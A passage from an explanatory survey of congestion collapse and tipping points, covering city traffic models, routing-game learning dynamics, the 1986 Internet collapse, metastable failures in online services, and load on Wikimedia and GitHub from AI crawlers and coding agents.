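As inflow rises from 150 to 198 vehicles a minute, the average time in the district (accumulation divided by outflow) increases only from 17 to 23 minutes, but the largest surge the district can absorb shrinks by four fifths. At 200, the two steady states merge in a bifurcation. Above 200, no steady state exists, and the district fills up even without a surge.

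Now suppose that inflow is normally 150 vehicles a minute and doubles when a stadium empties. If the doubled inflow lasts 40 minutes, the district holds about 7,000 vehicles by the end and slowly clears once inflow returns to 150. If it lasts 45 minutes, the district holds about 7,700, and accumulation keeps growing even after inflow returns to 150. It grows slowly at first and reaches 10,000 about 50 minutes later, although inflow during that time is only three quarters of the most the district can handle.

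The process gets harder to stop as it goes on. At 8,000 vehicles the outflow is 128 a minute, so the district can recover if inflow is below that. At 9,000 inflow must be below 72 a minute, and at 10,000 the outflow is zero, so no reduction in inflow helps. Gridlock on real streets is less permanent, since cars at the edge of a jam can often still leave, but the San Francisco simulation shows the same tendency.

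The example keeps inflow constant, but cars can't enter a street that is already full. Daganzo therefore examined a congested ring road where cars enter and leave more slowly as the road fills. If the road is narrow and trips are long, cars can still enter faster than they leave. Suppose four cars leave for every five that enter, and the ring has room for 700 more. Each group of five entries uses up one space, so after 3,500 entries the ring is full and nothing moves. Drivers still waiting at the ramps never get on. If cars entered the same ring only as fast as others left, it could serve a queue of any length.

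The Yokohama data support only part of this account. They show a falling branch, but the district passed the peak in the weekday rush hour and returned as traffic eased, so the data contain no jam that sustained itself at ordinary inflow. Geroliminis and Daganzo also found no hysteresis in the curve itself, since flow at a given occupancy was the same whether congestion was building up or clearing. This is compatible with hysteresis in response to load, because the equation above gives the district two possible states at the same inflow even though *G*(*n*) is a single curve.

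Near the tipping point, chance can decide the outcome. *Network breakdown "at the edge of chaos" in multi-agent traffic simulations* (2008) reports that huge jams frequently spread over much of a simulated road network for no apparent reason. Small changes in travellers' behaviour could cause huge changes in the network's load.

### How jammed streets hold one another up

The accumulation model assumes the falling branch. In his lecture, Arnott asks what causes it, since outflow would never fall if queueing cars always passed through junctions at full capacity. One answer is spillback, in which a queue fills its street and cars from the street behind can no longer enter. A car that drives into the junction anyway gets stuck there and also blocks the cross traffic. If four full streets surround a block, the first car on each may be waiting for a space on the next, so none can move.

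Mazloumian, Geroliminis and Helbing (2011), in *The Spatial Variability of Vehicle Densities as Determinant of Urban Network Capacity*, simulated traffic on a grid of 900 junctions joined by one-way streets 200 metres long. The number of cars was fixed, and they started evenly spaced. At each junction a car went straight on or turned with equal probability. If its chosen street was full, it waited and held up the cars behind it. Congestion became uneven even though demand and traffic lights were the same everywhere. With more than 30 cars per kilometre, about a fifth of the jam density, average flow declined over time.

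Traffic at the same average density could be anywhere from free-flowing to gridlocked, depending on how unevenly the cars had spread and therefore how many streets were full, so accumulation alone does not determine outflow. *Properties of a well-defined Macroscopic Fundamental Diagram for urban traffic* warns against expecting a curve as clean as Yokohama's in every city, because the curve depends on how density is distributed over the network. In a city where traffic is unevenly spread, the tipping point is better thought of as a range of accumulations in which breakdown becomes likely.

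Jung and Eom (2025), in *Modeling Multistability and Hysteresis in Urban Traffic Dynamics*, used speed records from Seoul, Chengdu, Seattle and New York to measure how real streets affect one another. The Seoul data covered 4,711 roads at five-minute intervals for three months. They counted a road as congested when its speed was abnormally low for that road, then measured how often free roads became congested and how often congested roads recovered, depending on how many of the roads directly ahead were congested.

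The probability that a free road became congested rose linearly with the number of congested roads ahead. Epidemiologists call this simple contagion, because each infected neighbour adds its own separate chance of infection. A jammed road can empty only into the roads ahead, and its recovery rate fell steeply as more of these were congested, whereas patients in a standard epidemic model recover at the same rate however many of their neighbours are ill. All four cities showed this pattern, although the results for Seattle and New York were noisier because the data were hourly and had many gaps. Jammed neighbours may not explain all of the slower recovery, because a road that has them is probably also in a busy area at a busy time, which would slow its recovery anyway.

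To see what hindered recovery does to a whole city, Jung and Eom changed the standard epidemic model. A congested road recovers at a base rate when the roads ahead are clear, and each congested road ahead multiplies that rate by a recovery ratio *ξ*, which is less than 1. *R* is the rate at which one congested road ahead causes congestion, divided by the base recovery rate. Suppose that every road leads to two others and that a share *z* of all roads is congested, spread at random. Then congestion grows when

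2*R*(1 − *z*) > (1 − *z* + *ξz*)².

The left side is the rate at which each congested road causes new congestion, and the right side is the average rate at which it recovers, both in units of the base recovery rate. With *R* = 0.4 and *ξ* = 0.2, the two sides compare as follows:

| Roads congested | Spread | Recovery | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.85 | shrinks |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.71 | shrinks |
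| 35% | 0.52 | 0.52 | balances (unstable) |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.27 | grows |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.08 | balances (stable) |
| 95% | 0.04 | 0.06 | shrinks |

When less than about 35 percent of roads are congested, the jams die out. Above that threshold, congestion grows until it covers about 90 percent of roads. As congestion spreads, roads become jammed at a slower rate because fewer free roads remain, and jammed roads recover at a slower rate because they have fewer free roads to empty into. In the middle of the range, the recovery rate falls faster than the rate at which roads become jammed.

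For *R* below 0.5, the two outcomes coexist only if *ξ* < ½(1 − √(1 − 2*R*)). With *R* = 0.4, *ξ* must be below about 0.28, so each jammed road ahead must cut the recovery rate by at least 72 percent. If recovery is unhindered (*ξ* = 1), congestion begins at *R* = 0.5 and increases gradually from zero, without hysteresis. With *ξ* = 0.2, a few jammed roads are enough to congest the city once *R* exceeds 0.5, and the share of congested roads jumps from almost nothing to about 94 percent. The jam then persists until *R* drops below 0.32. Hysteresis also disappears if each road leads to only one other, so it requires a branching network.

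Jung and Eom tested the formula in a simulated grid of 900 road segments, raising *R* step by step and then lowering it. The grid recovered at about the predicted values of *R* but broke down earlier than predicted, which they attribute to local clusters of congestion that the formula averages out. The evidence for two stable states in a real city remains indirect, because Jung and Eom observed only the rules for single roads in traffic data and derived the jump and the delayed recovery from the model.

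City-wide data show a steep rise in congestion but do not settle whether overload destroys road capacity. Olmos (2026), in *Thermodynamic phase transitions reveal the resilience structure of urban traffic congestion*, compared daily congestion with visits to workplaces in 46 Latin American and Caribbean cities during the pandemic, which produced an unusually wide range of traffic. In most cities, congestion followed an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. The steep part was sharper in denser cities. Olmos describes this as a phase transition. However, an S-curve gives only one level of congestion for each level of mobility, and the formula behind it treats road segments as independent of one another. Each data point also covers a whole day, so the data could not show streets staying jammed in the evening at a load they had carried in the morning.

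### The parts played by physics and self-interest

Gridlock can occur without selfish drivers. The cars in Mazloumian and colleagues' simulation turned at random. In *Slower but Faster*, Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing (2026) fixed every vehicle's route in advance, and their irregular network of 16 roundabouts still broke down sharply when average demand reached about 3.1 times the base load of 1,472 vehicles an hour. They also tested the same streets and trips with self-organising traffic signals, which respond to the vehicles approaching each junction. Delays beyond that load were then lower, and surges made almost no difference. The load at which a network fails therefore depends on the rules at its junctions as well as on its size.

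Self-interest affects overload through the inflow, because drivers who enter a district freely weigh only their own time and don't consider where its outflow curve peaks. The externality also changes once the district passes that peak. An extra car slows other drivers before the peak but still increases the number of trips the district completes per minute, while past the peak it reduces that number.

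In the district that jams at 10,000 vehicles, a trip takes 25 minutes with 5,000 vehicles inside, 31 with 6,000, and about 42 with 7,000. A driver who enters at 7,000 notices only how long her own trip takes, but her car also lowers the outflow by about 0.03 vehicles a minute, so other drivers complete 1.3 fewer trips while she is there. The loss is half a trip at 6,000 vehicles and zero at 5,000.

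Self-interest can also limit congestion, because long delays deter people from setting out. If inflow falls faster than outflow as the district fills, even a point on the falling branch can be stable. This depends on whether people can see the jam in time and have an alternative, such as leaving at another hour.

### Whether the choice of departure time leads past the peak

Vickrey's 1969 bottleneck model is the standard account of how commuters choose when to leave. Everyone wants to arrive at the same time but must pass through a bottleneck of fixed capacity. Those who arrive on time queue longest, while those who avoid the queue arrive too early or too late. In equilibrium, the combined cost of queueing and of arriving early or late is the same for everyone.

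Suppose 6,000 people start work at nine and the bottleneck passes 3,000 cars an hour, so the rush lasts two hours. Each hour of travel costs a commuter $20, each hour of being early $10 and each hour of being late $40. The first commuter arrives 96 minutes early without queueing, the last arrives 24 minutes late, and one who arrives at exactly nine queues for 48 minutes. Each of them bears a cost of $16. On average, queueing accounts for half of that cost. A toll that matched the queueing cost at each arrival time would remove the queue without changing when anyone arrives. Selfish timing is therefore wasteful in this model, but it can't cause a collapse, because 3,000 cars an hour get through however long the queue is.

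Arnott (2011), in *A Bathtub Model of Traffic Congestion*, replaced the bottleneck with a district whose outflow falls when it is too full. Vickrey had compared Manhattan to a bathtub that drains more slowly once the water is above a critical height. Arnott used the same three costs as in the example above. He assumed an average trip of 5 miles, a speed of 20 mph on empty streets, and Greenshields' straight line, which puts maximum flow at 10 mph. For early departures, a commuter's expected cost is the cost of a 5-mile trip at the current speed, plus $10 for every hour left until nine o'clock.

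In Arnott's example, the cost of the trip plus the cost of starting early is always $40. At 5:30 a.m. the trip costs $5 at 20 mph and the early start costs $35. At 6:00 speed has fallen to 10 mph, so the trip costs $10 and the early start $30. Because the early-start cost keeps falling for later departures, speed must keep falling to raise the trip cost by the same amount. More cars must therefore enter the district than leave it, even though flow has passed its peak. By nine, traffic moves at 2.5 mph and flow is 44 percent of capacity. If a planner chose the departure times, speed would never drop below about 11 mph, and adding one more commuter would cost society $37. The ideal toll would raise each commuter's total cost to $37, so everyone would be better off than at $40, even if the authorities wasted all the revenue.

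In Arnott's model, people's selfish choices of when to travel are enough to push a district past the point where traffic flow peaks. Gridlock does not follow, because people stop setting out once leaving later no longer benefits them, and the streets then clear. Arnott chose the low speed at nine to make the example striking. The solution depends on assuming that trip lengths follow an exponential distribution and that people learn the length of their trip only after they set out. Arnott calls both assumptions unrealistic, but made them because the equations are otherwise extremely hard to solve.

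Replies to this work dispute whether passing the point of peak flow is a sign of waste. Fosgerau (2015), in *Congestion in the bathtub*, found that in the simplest version of his model the unregulated equilibrium is also the best among a wide range of possible outcomes, and that any reasonable toll would make people worse off. Tolls bring large gains when there is hypercongestion and travellers differ. Arnott and Kilani, in *Social Optimum in the Basic Bathtub Model*, gave all commuters the same trip length and found that hypercongestion may occur even when a planner chooses the departure times. Presumably the planner accepts some loss of flow because spreading trips out further would bring people to work at less convenient times.

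*Hypercongestion in downtown metropolis* (Fosgerau and Small, 2012) comes closer to Arnott's original conclusion. It models a bottleneck whose capacity drops when the queue is long, and shows that tolls or entry limits that prevent this drop can benefit travellers even before counting toll revenue.

The disagreement comes largely from what each model simplifies. Arnott and Kokoza, in *A Model of Rush-Hour Traffic in an Isotropic Downtown Area*, write that models with realistic traffic physics are mathematically intractable and that no approximation is generally accepted. In the versions they could solve, groups of commuters depart at the same instant, whereas commuters in Arnott's bathtub model depart in a steady stream.

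Measurements support the claim that cities pass the peak more strongly than they support any one explanation for it. Arnott cites studies of Beijing and Rome which found that a considerable part of downtown congestion delay occurred in hypercongested traffic. But the equilibrium models describe commuters who already know how congestion develops over the morning, not a driver who runs into a stadium crowd without having had the chance to choose another hour.

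## Congestion collapse in computer networks and online services

A shared computer network can carry less traffic when it is overloaded, just as the roads in a crowded city centre can. One of the simplest examples is ALOHA, a radio network that the University of Hawaii developed around 1970 (Abramson, 1985, *Development of the ALOHANET*). All terminals send on the same channel. In the slotted version, each message fills one of a series of equal time slots. If two terminals send in the same slot, neither message gets through and both terminals must try again later.

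Suppose *n* terminals have a message waiting and each sends with probability *p* in every time slot. A message gets through only if exactly one terminal sends, which happens with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). With *p* = 0.1, the channel delivers an average of 0.39 messages per slot for 10 senders, 0.14 for 30 and 0.03 for 50. Deliveries fall because each terminal keeps sending as often as before while the number of senders grows. If 30 senders each used *p* = 1/30 instead, the channel would deliver 0.37 messages per slot, almost as many as with 10 senders at *p* = 0.1.

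### A channel with two stable states

Suppose 50 terminals share the channel and hold at most one message each. In each slot, a terminal with nothing to send produces a new message with probability 0.008, and a waiting terminal sends with probability 0.1.

| Terminals waiting | New messages per slot | Delivered per slot | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.24 | grows |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.35 | balances (stable) |
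| 15 | 0.28 | 0.34 | shrinks |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | balances (unstable) |
| 35 | 0.12 | 0.10 | grows |
| 44 | 0.05 | 0.05 | balances (stable) |

Normally about six terminals are waiting, and a message takes about 17 slots to get through. If more than 25 are waiting, the backlog grows to 44 and a message takes about 900 slots. The tipping point arises for the same reason as in the accumulation model of gridlock, where outflow falls once a district is too full. The jam stops short of a standstill because waiting terminals produce no new messages. Which terminals send in each slot is random, so a long enough run of collisions can push the backlog past 25 without any outside shock.

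Lowering *p* to 0.04 removes the jammed state. The only steady state then has 12 terminals waiting, and a message takes about 39 slots. Ordinary messages take more than twice as long, but the channel recovers from any backlog. In general, a channel with *N* terminals has a single steady state if *p* is at most about 2/*N*.

### Senders that set their own probability

A self-interested sender has no reason to keep its sending probability *p* low. If 10 senders each transmit in a slot with *p* = 0.1, each gets an average of 0.039 messages through per slot. If one of them starts sending in every slot, its average rises tenfold to 0.39 and the other nine get nothing through, so the total stays the same. If a second sender does the same, every slot contains a collision and no messages get through.

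The second sender loses nothing by this, since the first had already shut it out. In *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha*, Canzian, Xiao and colleagues (2012) prove that when attempts are free, a sender can never do better than sending in every slot, whatever the others do. They call the result network collapse. Their concern is practical, because other researchers had already replaced the sharing rules in a commercial Wi-Fi chip with their own.

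A cost per attempt changes the outcome. MacKenzie and Wicker, in *Stability of Multipacket Slotted Aloha with Selfish Users and Perfect Information*, set the value of a delivered message at 1 and the cost of each attempt at *c*, for example in battery power. With many senders, sending is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else stays silent is at least *c*. If the senders make *γ* attempts per slot on average, that chance is e^(−*γ*). Attempts therefore settle at *γ* = −ln *c*, and the channel delivers −*c* ln *c* messages per slot:

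| Cost of an attempt | Attempts per slot | Delivered per slot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

When each transmission attempt costs 1/e (about 0.37) of the message's value, selfish senders get as many messages through as a central controller could. Each sender lowers its probability of transmitting as the number of senders grows, because an attempt that is likely to collide is not worth its cost. When an attempt costs only a hundredth of the message's value, an eighth as many messages get through.

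*On the Asymptotic Behavior of Selfish Transmitters Sharing a Common Channel* (Inaltekin, Chiang and colleagues, 2008) models senders who incur a penalty only when a transmission fails. As the number of identical senders grows, their combined attempts per slot approach an average of ln((1 + *c*)/*c*), where *c* is the penalty for a failure divided by the value of a success. If the penalty equals the value, senders make about 0.69 attempts per slot in total, whether there are a thousand of them or a million, and about 0.35 messages per slot get through.

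*Impact of Transmission Cost on Age of Information at Nash Equilibrium* (Badia, 2021) reports a similar result for senders that want their information to be as fresh as possible. The price of anarchy in that game has no upper limit, but the best equilibrium approaches the optimum as the transmission cost rises.

MacKenzie and Wicker assume that every sender knows how many others are waiting, and they warn that their results may not carry over to senders who have to guess. They also note that a designer can't simply choose *c*, since it depends on things like batteries and transmitters. A phone uses significant power on each attempt, but for a program in a data centre that repeats a request over a wire, *c* is close to zero, which puts the program near the top of the table.

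### The Internet collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the connection between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A page of text that had taken half a second now took nearly seven minutes. This was the first of a series of such collapses. The Internet had only 10,000 users at the time, according to *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, a history from the US research network ESnet.

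The cause was how computers dealt with missing data. Under TCP, the rules by which most Internet programs send data, the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, and the sender resends any packet not acknowledged in time. When a queue builds up, packets arrive late, and a sender with a short timer resends packets that are still on their way. Suppose a link carries 100 packets per second, the queue takes 3.5 seconds to cross, and senders resend each packet once a second until it is acknowledged. Each packet then enters the queue four times. The link is fully busy, but only 25 of the 100 packets it carries each second are useful, and the duplicates keep the queue long.

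*Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson's 1988 paper diagnosing the collapse, reported that the version of TCP in Berkeley UNIX was faulty. Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels rewrote it on the principle that a new packet should enter a full connection only when an old one has left. Daganzo's congested ring road avoids gridlock under the same condition.

The new senders start slowly and speed up only as acknowledgements come back. They estimate the delay and its variability so that they don't mistake a slow packet for a lost one. If a packet goes missing, the sender treats the loss as a sign of congestion and halves the number of packets it keeps in transit, then adds about one per round trip. If resending the packet also fails, the sender waits twice as long before the next attempt, which engineers call backing off. According to ESnet, the Internet still uses Jacobson's solution.

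These senders ran the software that came with their computers and had not chosen to be selfish. When developers changed the software's defaults, the behaviour of a large part of the population changed too.

### Whether backing off survives self-interest

A sender that doesn't slow down when the network is congested gets the capacity that the others give up. In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), Akella, Seshan and colleagues asked whether the Internet would remain stable if every sender exploited this. In their "TCP Game", each sender tries to get as much data through as possible by choosing how fast to speed up while packets are getting through and how sharply to slow down after a loss. They worked out the equilibria by analysis and simulation.

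With the TCP of the 1990s and simple routers that discard packets only when their queue is full, the equilibria among self-interested senders were reasonably efficient. That version of TCP recovered badly from losing several packets at once and often stopped sending until a timer ran out, so aggressive senders were hurt by the losses they caused. Later versions let the receiver report exactly which packets are missing, so the sender can replace them with little delay. Aggression then benefits the individual sender, everyone becomes aggressive, and the equilibria are very inefficient.

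Better loss recovery had thus removed the penalty that restrained selfish senders, much as a lower *c* does in ALOHA. Akella and colleagues found that a simple router rule was enough to restore efficiency. The router compares each arriving packet with one drawn at random from its queue and discards both if they belong to the same sender, which happens most often to senders with the most packets in the queue.

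### Failures that outlast their cause

Websites and cloud services fail in a way that resembles the collapse of 1986. A service normally consists of many programs that send one another requests, and a program that gets no answer in time usually tries again. A service has passed a tipping point in the strict sense when a temporary event overloads it and the overload continues after the event ends. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for this kind of overload.

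Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests per second, in order of arrival, and users make 600 per second. If a user's program gets no answer within 2 seconds, it resends the request, up to two times. The service can't detect that the program has stopped waiting for an earlier copy, so it still processes that copy.

If the service stops for 2 seconds, 1,200 requests pile up. The queue is just short enough for answers to arrive in time, and it clears in 3 seconds.

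If the stop lasts 3 seconds, the first programs have begun to repeat their requests before service resumes. The queue then holds 1,800 original requests and 600 repeats, so a new request waits 2.4 seconds, which is too long. Within another second, every request is arriving three times. The service receives 1,800 requests per second but can answer only 1,000, so the queue grows by 800 a second. Although the service is running at full speed, all its answers arrive too late. The extra second of interruption therefore causes an outage that lasts until somebody intervenes, instead of a brief delay, even though demand is only 60 percent of capacity.

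To clear the jam without changing the programs, demand would have to fall until three times the number of requests fits within capacity. That depends on how often the programs try:

| Repeats allowed | Load in a jam, relative to demand | Jam clears if demand is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1,000 per second |
| 1 | 2× | 500 per second |
| 2 | 3× | 333 per second |
| 5 | 6× | 167 per second |
| No limit | No limit | No safe level |

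With two repeats, the service has two stable states at any demand between 333 and 1,000 requests per second. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that a service is safe from metastable failure if its normal load is below *C*/(*w*·*v*), where *C* is its normal capacity, *w* is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and *v* is the largest factor by which feedback can cut capacity. If repeats can triple the load and a shortage of memory can halve the capacity, the service is safe at loads below a sixth of its normal capacity.

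Few operators would leave five sixths of their machines idle. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests per second. A cache, which keeps copies of popular answers, handles 90 percent of requests, so the site can serve 3,000 per second. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. Its answers time out, so the cache never refills. Huang and colleagues say the site was efficient but in a "vulnerable state" before the failure, and that operators largely guess how much vulnerability to accept. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) try to replace this guesswork with a combination of queueing models, simulators and test services.

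Huang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of public incident reports to see how often this happens. They found 21 likely cases and added one at Twitter that some of them knew firsthand. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the cases, and in over 55 percent of them engineers had to turn away part of the load to recover. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted three days. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade were of this kind.

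The sample is small and leans towards severe failures, since companies rarely publish reports on minor ones. Some reports were also vague about what kept the failure going, so the classification rests partly on judgement. But one recovery also supports the safe-load rule. A database cluster running at 10 to 30 percent of its capacity recovered by itself from a large surge with many repeats.

These outages can happen without anyone wanting them, because repeating a failed request benefits the program that does it. If one request in 100 fails at random, two repeats reduce the failures to one in a million. The engineer Brooker (2021) says that repeating requests lowers error rates on ordinary days but makes a storm of repeats more likely. He also thinks Bronson and colleagues overstate the novelty of their idea, which control engineers and operations researchers have known for years.

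Programs can also overload a service by acting at the same moment. Charapko (2024) describes an application in which every active client ran the same demanding database task once a day, on the same timer. The database worked well until the timer went off. Total daily demand did not indicate the risk, as with the seven agents that acted on a single coin toss.

### AI crawlers on Wikipedia

Since 2024, a growing part of the load on public websites has come from AI companies' crawlers, programs that copy pages and images to train models. One of the best-documented cases is the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, the Foundation's 2025 presentation to Internet engineers, reported that its bandwidth use had risen by 50 percent since January 2024, largely because of bots. The bots visited the Foundation's bug tracker and code-review site as well as Wikipedia.

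In April, The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, carried a statement in which the Wikimedia Foundation attributed 65 percent of its most expensive traffic to bots. People tend to request the same popular pages, which the caches hold. Crawlers request everything, including pages that nobody has opened for months, and requests for those pages go on to the main data centres, where they are more expensive to serve. Suppose people make 1,000 requests per second and the cache answers 90 percent of them, while crawlers make 200 and the cache answers none. The crawlers then account for a sixth of all requests but two thirds of those that reach the data centre.

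This was high load rather than a tipping point. The Foundation reported rising costs and a great deal of staff time spent, but no self-sustaining collapse. More worryingly, it observed that the higher baseline left less room for surges, such as those after a major news event. Higher inflow has the same effect in the accumulation model.

### Coding agents on GitHub

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts program code, is a closer example. In an April 2026 update, GitHub (2026) said that it had begun expanding its capacity tenfold in October 2025 and had decided by February that it needed to plan for thirty times its current scale. It named AI agents that write and submit code as the main reason. In its report for May, GitHub (2026) listed nine incidents and again attributed the growth in traffic largely to AI-assisted and agentic work. Commits, the saved changes to code, rose from 1.4 billion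 a month in April to 2.9 billion in August, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026).

Three of the August incidents were overloads for which GitHub (2026) published a detailed account in its monthly report:

| Date | Duration | What set it off | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | 10 h 42 min | A routine software update briefly removed some capacity | Machines kept retrying jobs that were no longer valid |
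| 17 August | 7 h 35 min | Traffic reached a new peak | A bug made client programs repeat login requests |
| 26 August | 2 h 50 min | A burst of events hit a busy database | No automatic limit on incoming work |

The first incident best fits the definition of a metastable failure. The update removed capacity only briefly, and engineers soon reversed it, but by then the load had shifted to other sites and overwhelmed them. Engineers stabilised the service after about two hours of adding capacity and holding back new work. The machines that run users' jobs then got stuck on invalid jobs, creating what GitHub called "a self-amplifying backlog". Some of the ten hours went on working through the queue, which any long outage would have required.

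The evidence for 17 August is more mixed. The overload began as a capacity shortage because a component failed to expand with traffic. Repeated requests then delayed the recovery. When engineers blocked these requests and shut down the saturated machines, most services recovered at once. Because they did both at about the same time, the effect of the repeated requests alone is unknown, as is whether the outage would have continued after the daily peak.

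GitHub wrote that the burst on 26 August pushed a database "past its tipping point". Moving the work to a second machine only partly helped. Engineers first set limits on incoming work that were slightly too high, then raised them step by step to avoid overwhelming the database again. One would expect this behavior from a system with hysteresis, but a long overload would look much the same, and GitHub didn't say in its account how long the burst lasted.

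The growth in AI agents contributed indirectly, by bringing GitHub so close to its limits that a routine update could set off a ten-hour outage. GitHub credits agents with much of its growth, but it has not said what share of the traffic they produced on those days. The repeated requests came from faulty client software and job-running machines, and nothing in GitHub's account suggests that a language model decided to retry. Not every overload in 2026 involved agents. GitHub thought that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, had probably caused the failure of its search system on 27 April.

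GitHub has since moved some jobs off one crowded cluster, cutting its peak processor use from 98 to 80 percent. If processor use is a fair measure of load, the cluster is still vulnerable under Huang and colleagues' rule whenever repeated requests can add more than a quarter to its load.

GitHub is also introducing retry budgets, which let a program repeat only a small share of its requests. In the example with 600 requests per second, a 10 percent budget would cap the load at 660, and the jam would clear without help. But GitHub announced these budgets for traffic between its own services. An outside agent with a deadline can still gain by retrying immediately, and it pays almost nothing for each attempt.

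## When learning agents stop settling on a stable division

Congestion can become unstable even if the resource keeps its full capacity. When many agents learn from the same delays and react strongly, they may crowd onto one road today and the other tomorrow. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2020) calculated the load at which this begins for multiplicative weights, a learning rule common in machine learning. Economists use a more general version of the rule to describe how people learn in experimental games.

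### The rule and its threshold

Each driver gives each road a weight and picks a road with probability proportional to its weight. After every day, she multiplies each road's weight by 1 − *ε* once for every minute the trip on it took, where the learning rate *ε* is between 0 and 1. If *ε* is 0.18 and one road was 5 minutes slower than the other, the slower road loses about 63 percent of its weight relative to the faster one. The model assumes that everyone hears the day's times for both roads, as from a traffic report.

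Suppose *N* drivers share the roads, and each car adds *α* minutes to the trip on the first road and *β* minutes to the trip on the second. If a share *x* takes the first road, the two trips take *αNx* and *βN*(1 − *x*) minutes. These are equal at *x* = *b* = *β*/(*α* + *β*), the Wardrop equilibrium. The share on the next day is

*x*′ = *x*/(*x* + (1 − *x*)·exp(*a*(*x* − *b*))), with *a* = *N*(*α* + *β*)·ln(1/(1 − *ε*)).

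The number *a* measures how strongly the whole population reacts. It grows with *N* because more drivers cause longer delays, and longer delays cause larger shifts in the weights.

To find the threshold, suppose the share is slightly off, at *b* + *d*. Under the formula, the logarithm of the odds *x*/(1 − *x*) changes by −*ad*. Near *b*, the share moves by *b*(1 − *b*) times the change in the log odds, so the next day's deviation is

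*d*′ = *d*(1 − *ab*(1 − *b*)).

Deviations die out only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires *a* < 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)). The limit is 8 if traffic splits evenly at equilibrium and about 22 if one road carries 90 percent of it. Chotibut and colleagues proved that below the limit the population reaches the equilibrium from any starting split that leaves some drivers on each road.

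On two identical roads where each car adds 0.01 minutes, drivers with *ε* = 0.18 have *a* ≈ *N*/250, so the limit of 8 corresponds to 2,000 drivers. This is the same threshold as in the earlier example, in which 5 percent of drivers switched for each minute of difference. Near an even split the two rules are almost identical, but they differ once the swings become large. Drivers with multiplicative weights settle into a two-day cycle whose size depends on the load:

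| Drivers | *a* | Share on the crowded road | Average trip (minutes) | Trip at an even split (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8 | 50% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2,250 | 9 | 78% | 14.7 | 11.3 |
| 2,500 | 10 | 86% | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| 3,000 | 12 | 93% | 26.1 | 15.0 |
| 4,000 | 16 | 98% | 38.3 | 20.0 |

With 2,500 drivers, about 86 percent take one road and 14 percent the other, and the next day the split reverses. The average trip takes 50 percent longer than it would at an even split. The price of anarchy is still exactly 1, because the even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum, but the drivers never reach it. As traffic gets heavier, the average trip time approaches twice the optimum, the same as if everybody took one road.

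The swings are reversible, as in the earlier example, but they make it less reassuring that the price of anarchy tends to 1 in heavy traffic, because that result assumes drivers find the equilibrium.

### Chaos and misleading averages

If the roads differ, heavier traffic eventually makes the daily split chaotic. As *a* rises, the two-day cycle gives way to a four-day cycle and then to longer ones, until the pattern no longer repeats. Chotibut and colleagues proved that with enough traffic there are cycles of every length, and infinitely many starting splits whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate.

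Suppose each car adds 0.012 minutes on the first road and 0.008 on the second, so that 40 percent of drivers take the first road at equilibrium. With 8,750 drivers and the same *ε*, *a* is 35. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, use these values of *a* and *b* to illustrate chaos. The formula gives the following shares on the first road for two starting splits that differ by only nine drivers:

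| Day | Start at 20.0% | Start at 20.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 22% |
| 6 | 15% | 16% |
| 9 | 54% | 45% |
| 13 | 88% | 73% |
| 15 | 29% | 97% |

Nothing in the model is random, but after two weeks a forecast would be useless unless the first day's count had been almost perfect.

Each road's long-run average share of traffic tends to its equilibrium share, whether the daily split is steady, cyclic or chaotic. Each day the log odds fall by *a*(*x* − *b*), so their total change is −*a* times the sum of the deviations from equilibrium. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the log odds stay within fixed limits. The sum of the deviations therefore does too, and the average deviation tends to zero as the number of days grows.

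With 2,500 drivers on the identical roads, each road takes 12.5 minutes on average. But it takes 21.4 minutes one day and 3.6 the next, and six out of seven drivers are on it on the slow day, so the average driver spends 18.8 minutes. In general, the average travel time is 1 + *V*/(*b*(1 − *b*)) times the optimum, where *V* is the variance of the daily share.

A single driver who always took the same road would average 12.5 minutes. The learners don't detect this because they compare the accumulated times of the two roads, which are about equal, and don't account for the time they lose by switching.

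### Other learning rules and steeper delays

Multiplicative weights is one of a family of rules called Follow-the-Regularized-Leader. An agent using one of these rules balances the total past cost of each option against a penalty for putting nearly all its weight on one option. Different penalties give different rules. In *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) proved that once demand is high enough, a large part of the family becomes unstable on two roads, and chaotic if the roads differ. The threshold depends on the penalty. For an even split, it is 8 with multiplicative weights and 16 with another common penalty, the logarithmic barrier.

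They also found a learning rule under which a stable equilibrium and chaos can coexist. With *b* = 0.61, the equilibrium is stable up to *a* ≈ 3.28, but at *a* = 3.25 some starting splits lead to the equilibrium and others to lasting fluctuations. A large disturbance could therefore push a settled population into fluctuations that continue after the disturbance ends. This would be a tipping point in the strict sense, although the roads lose no capacity. Such a tipping point cannot occur with multiplicative weights, because a stable equilibrium then attracts every starting split.

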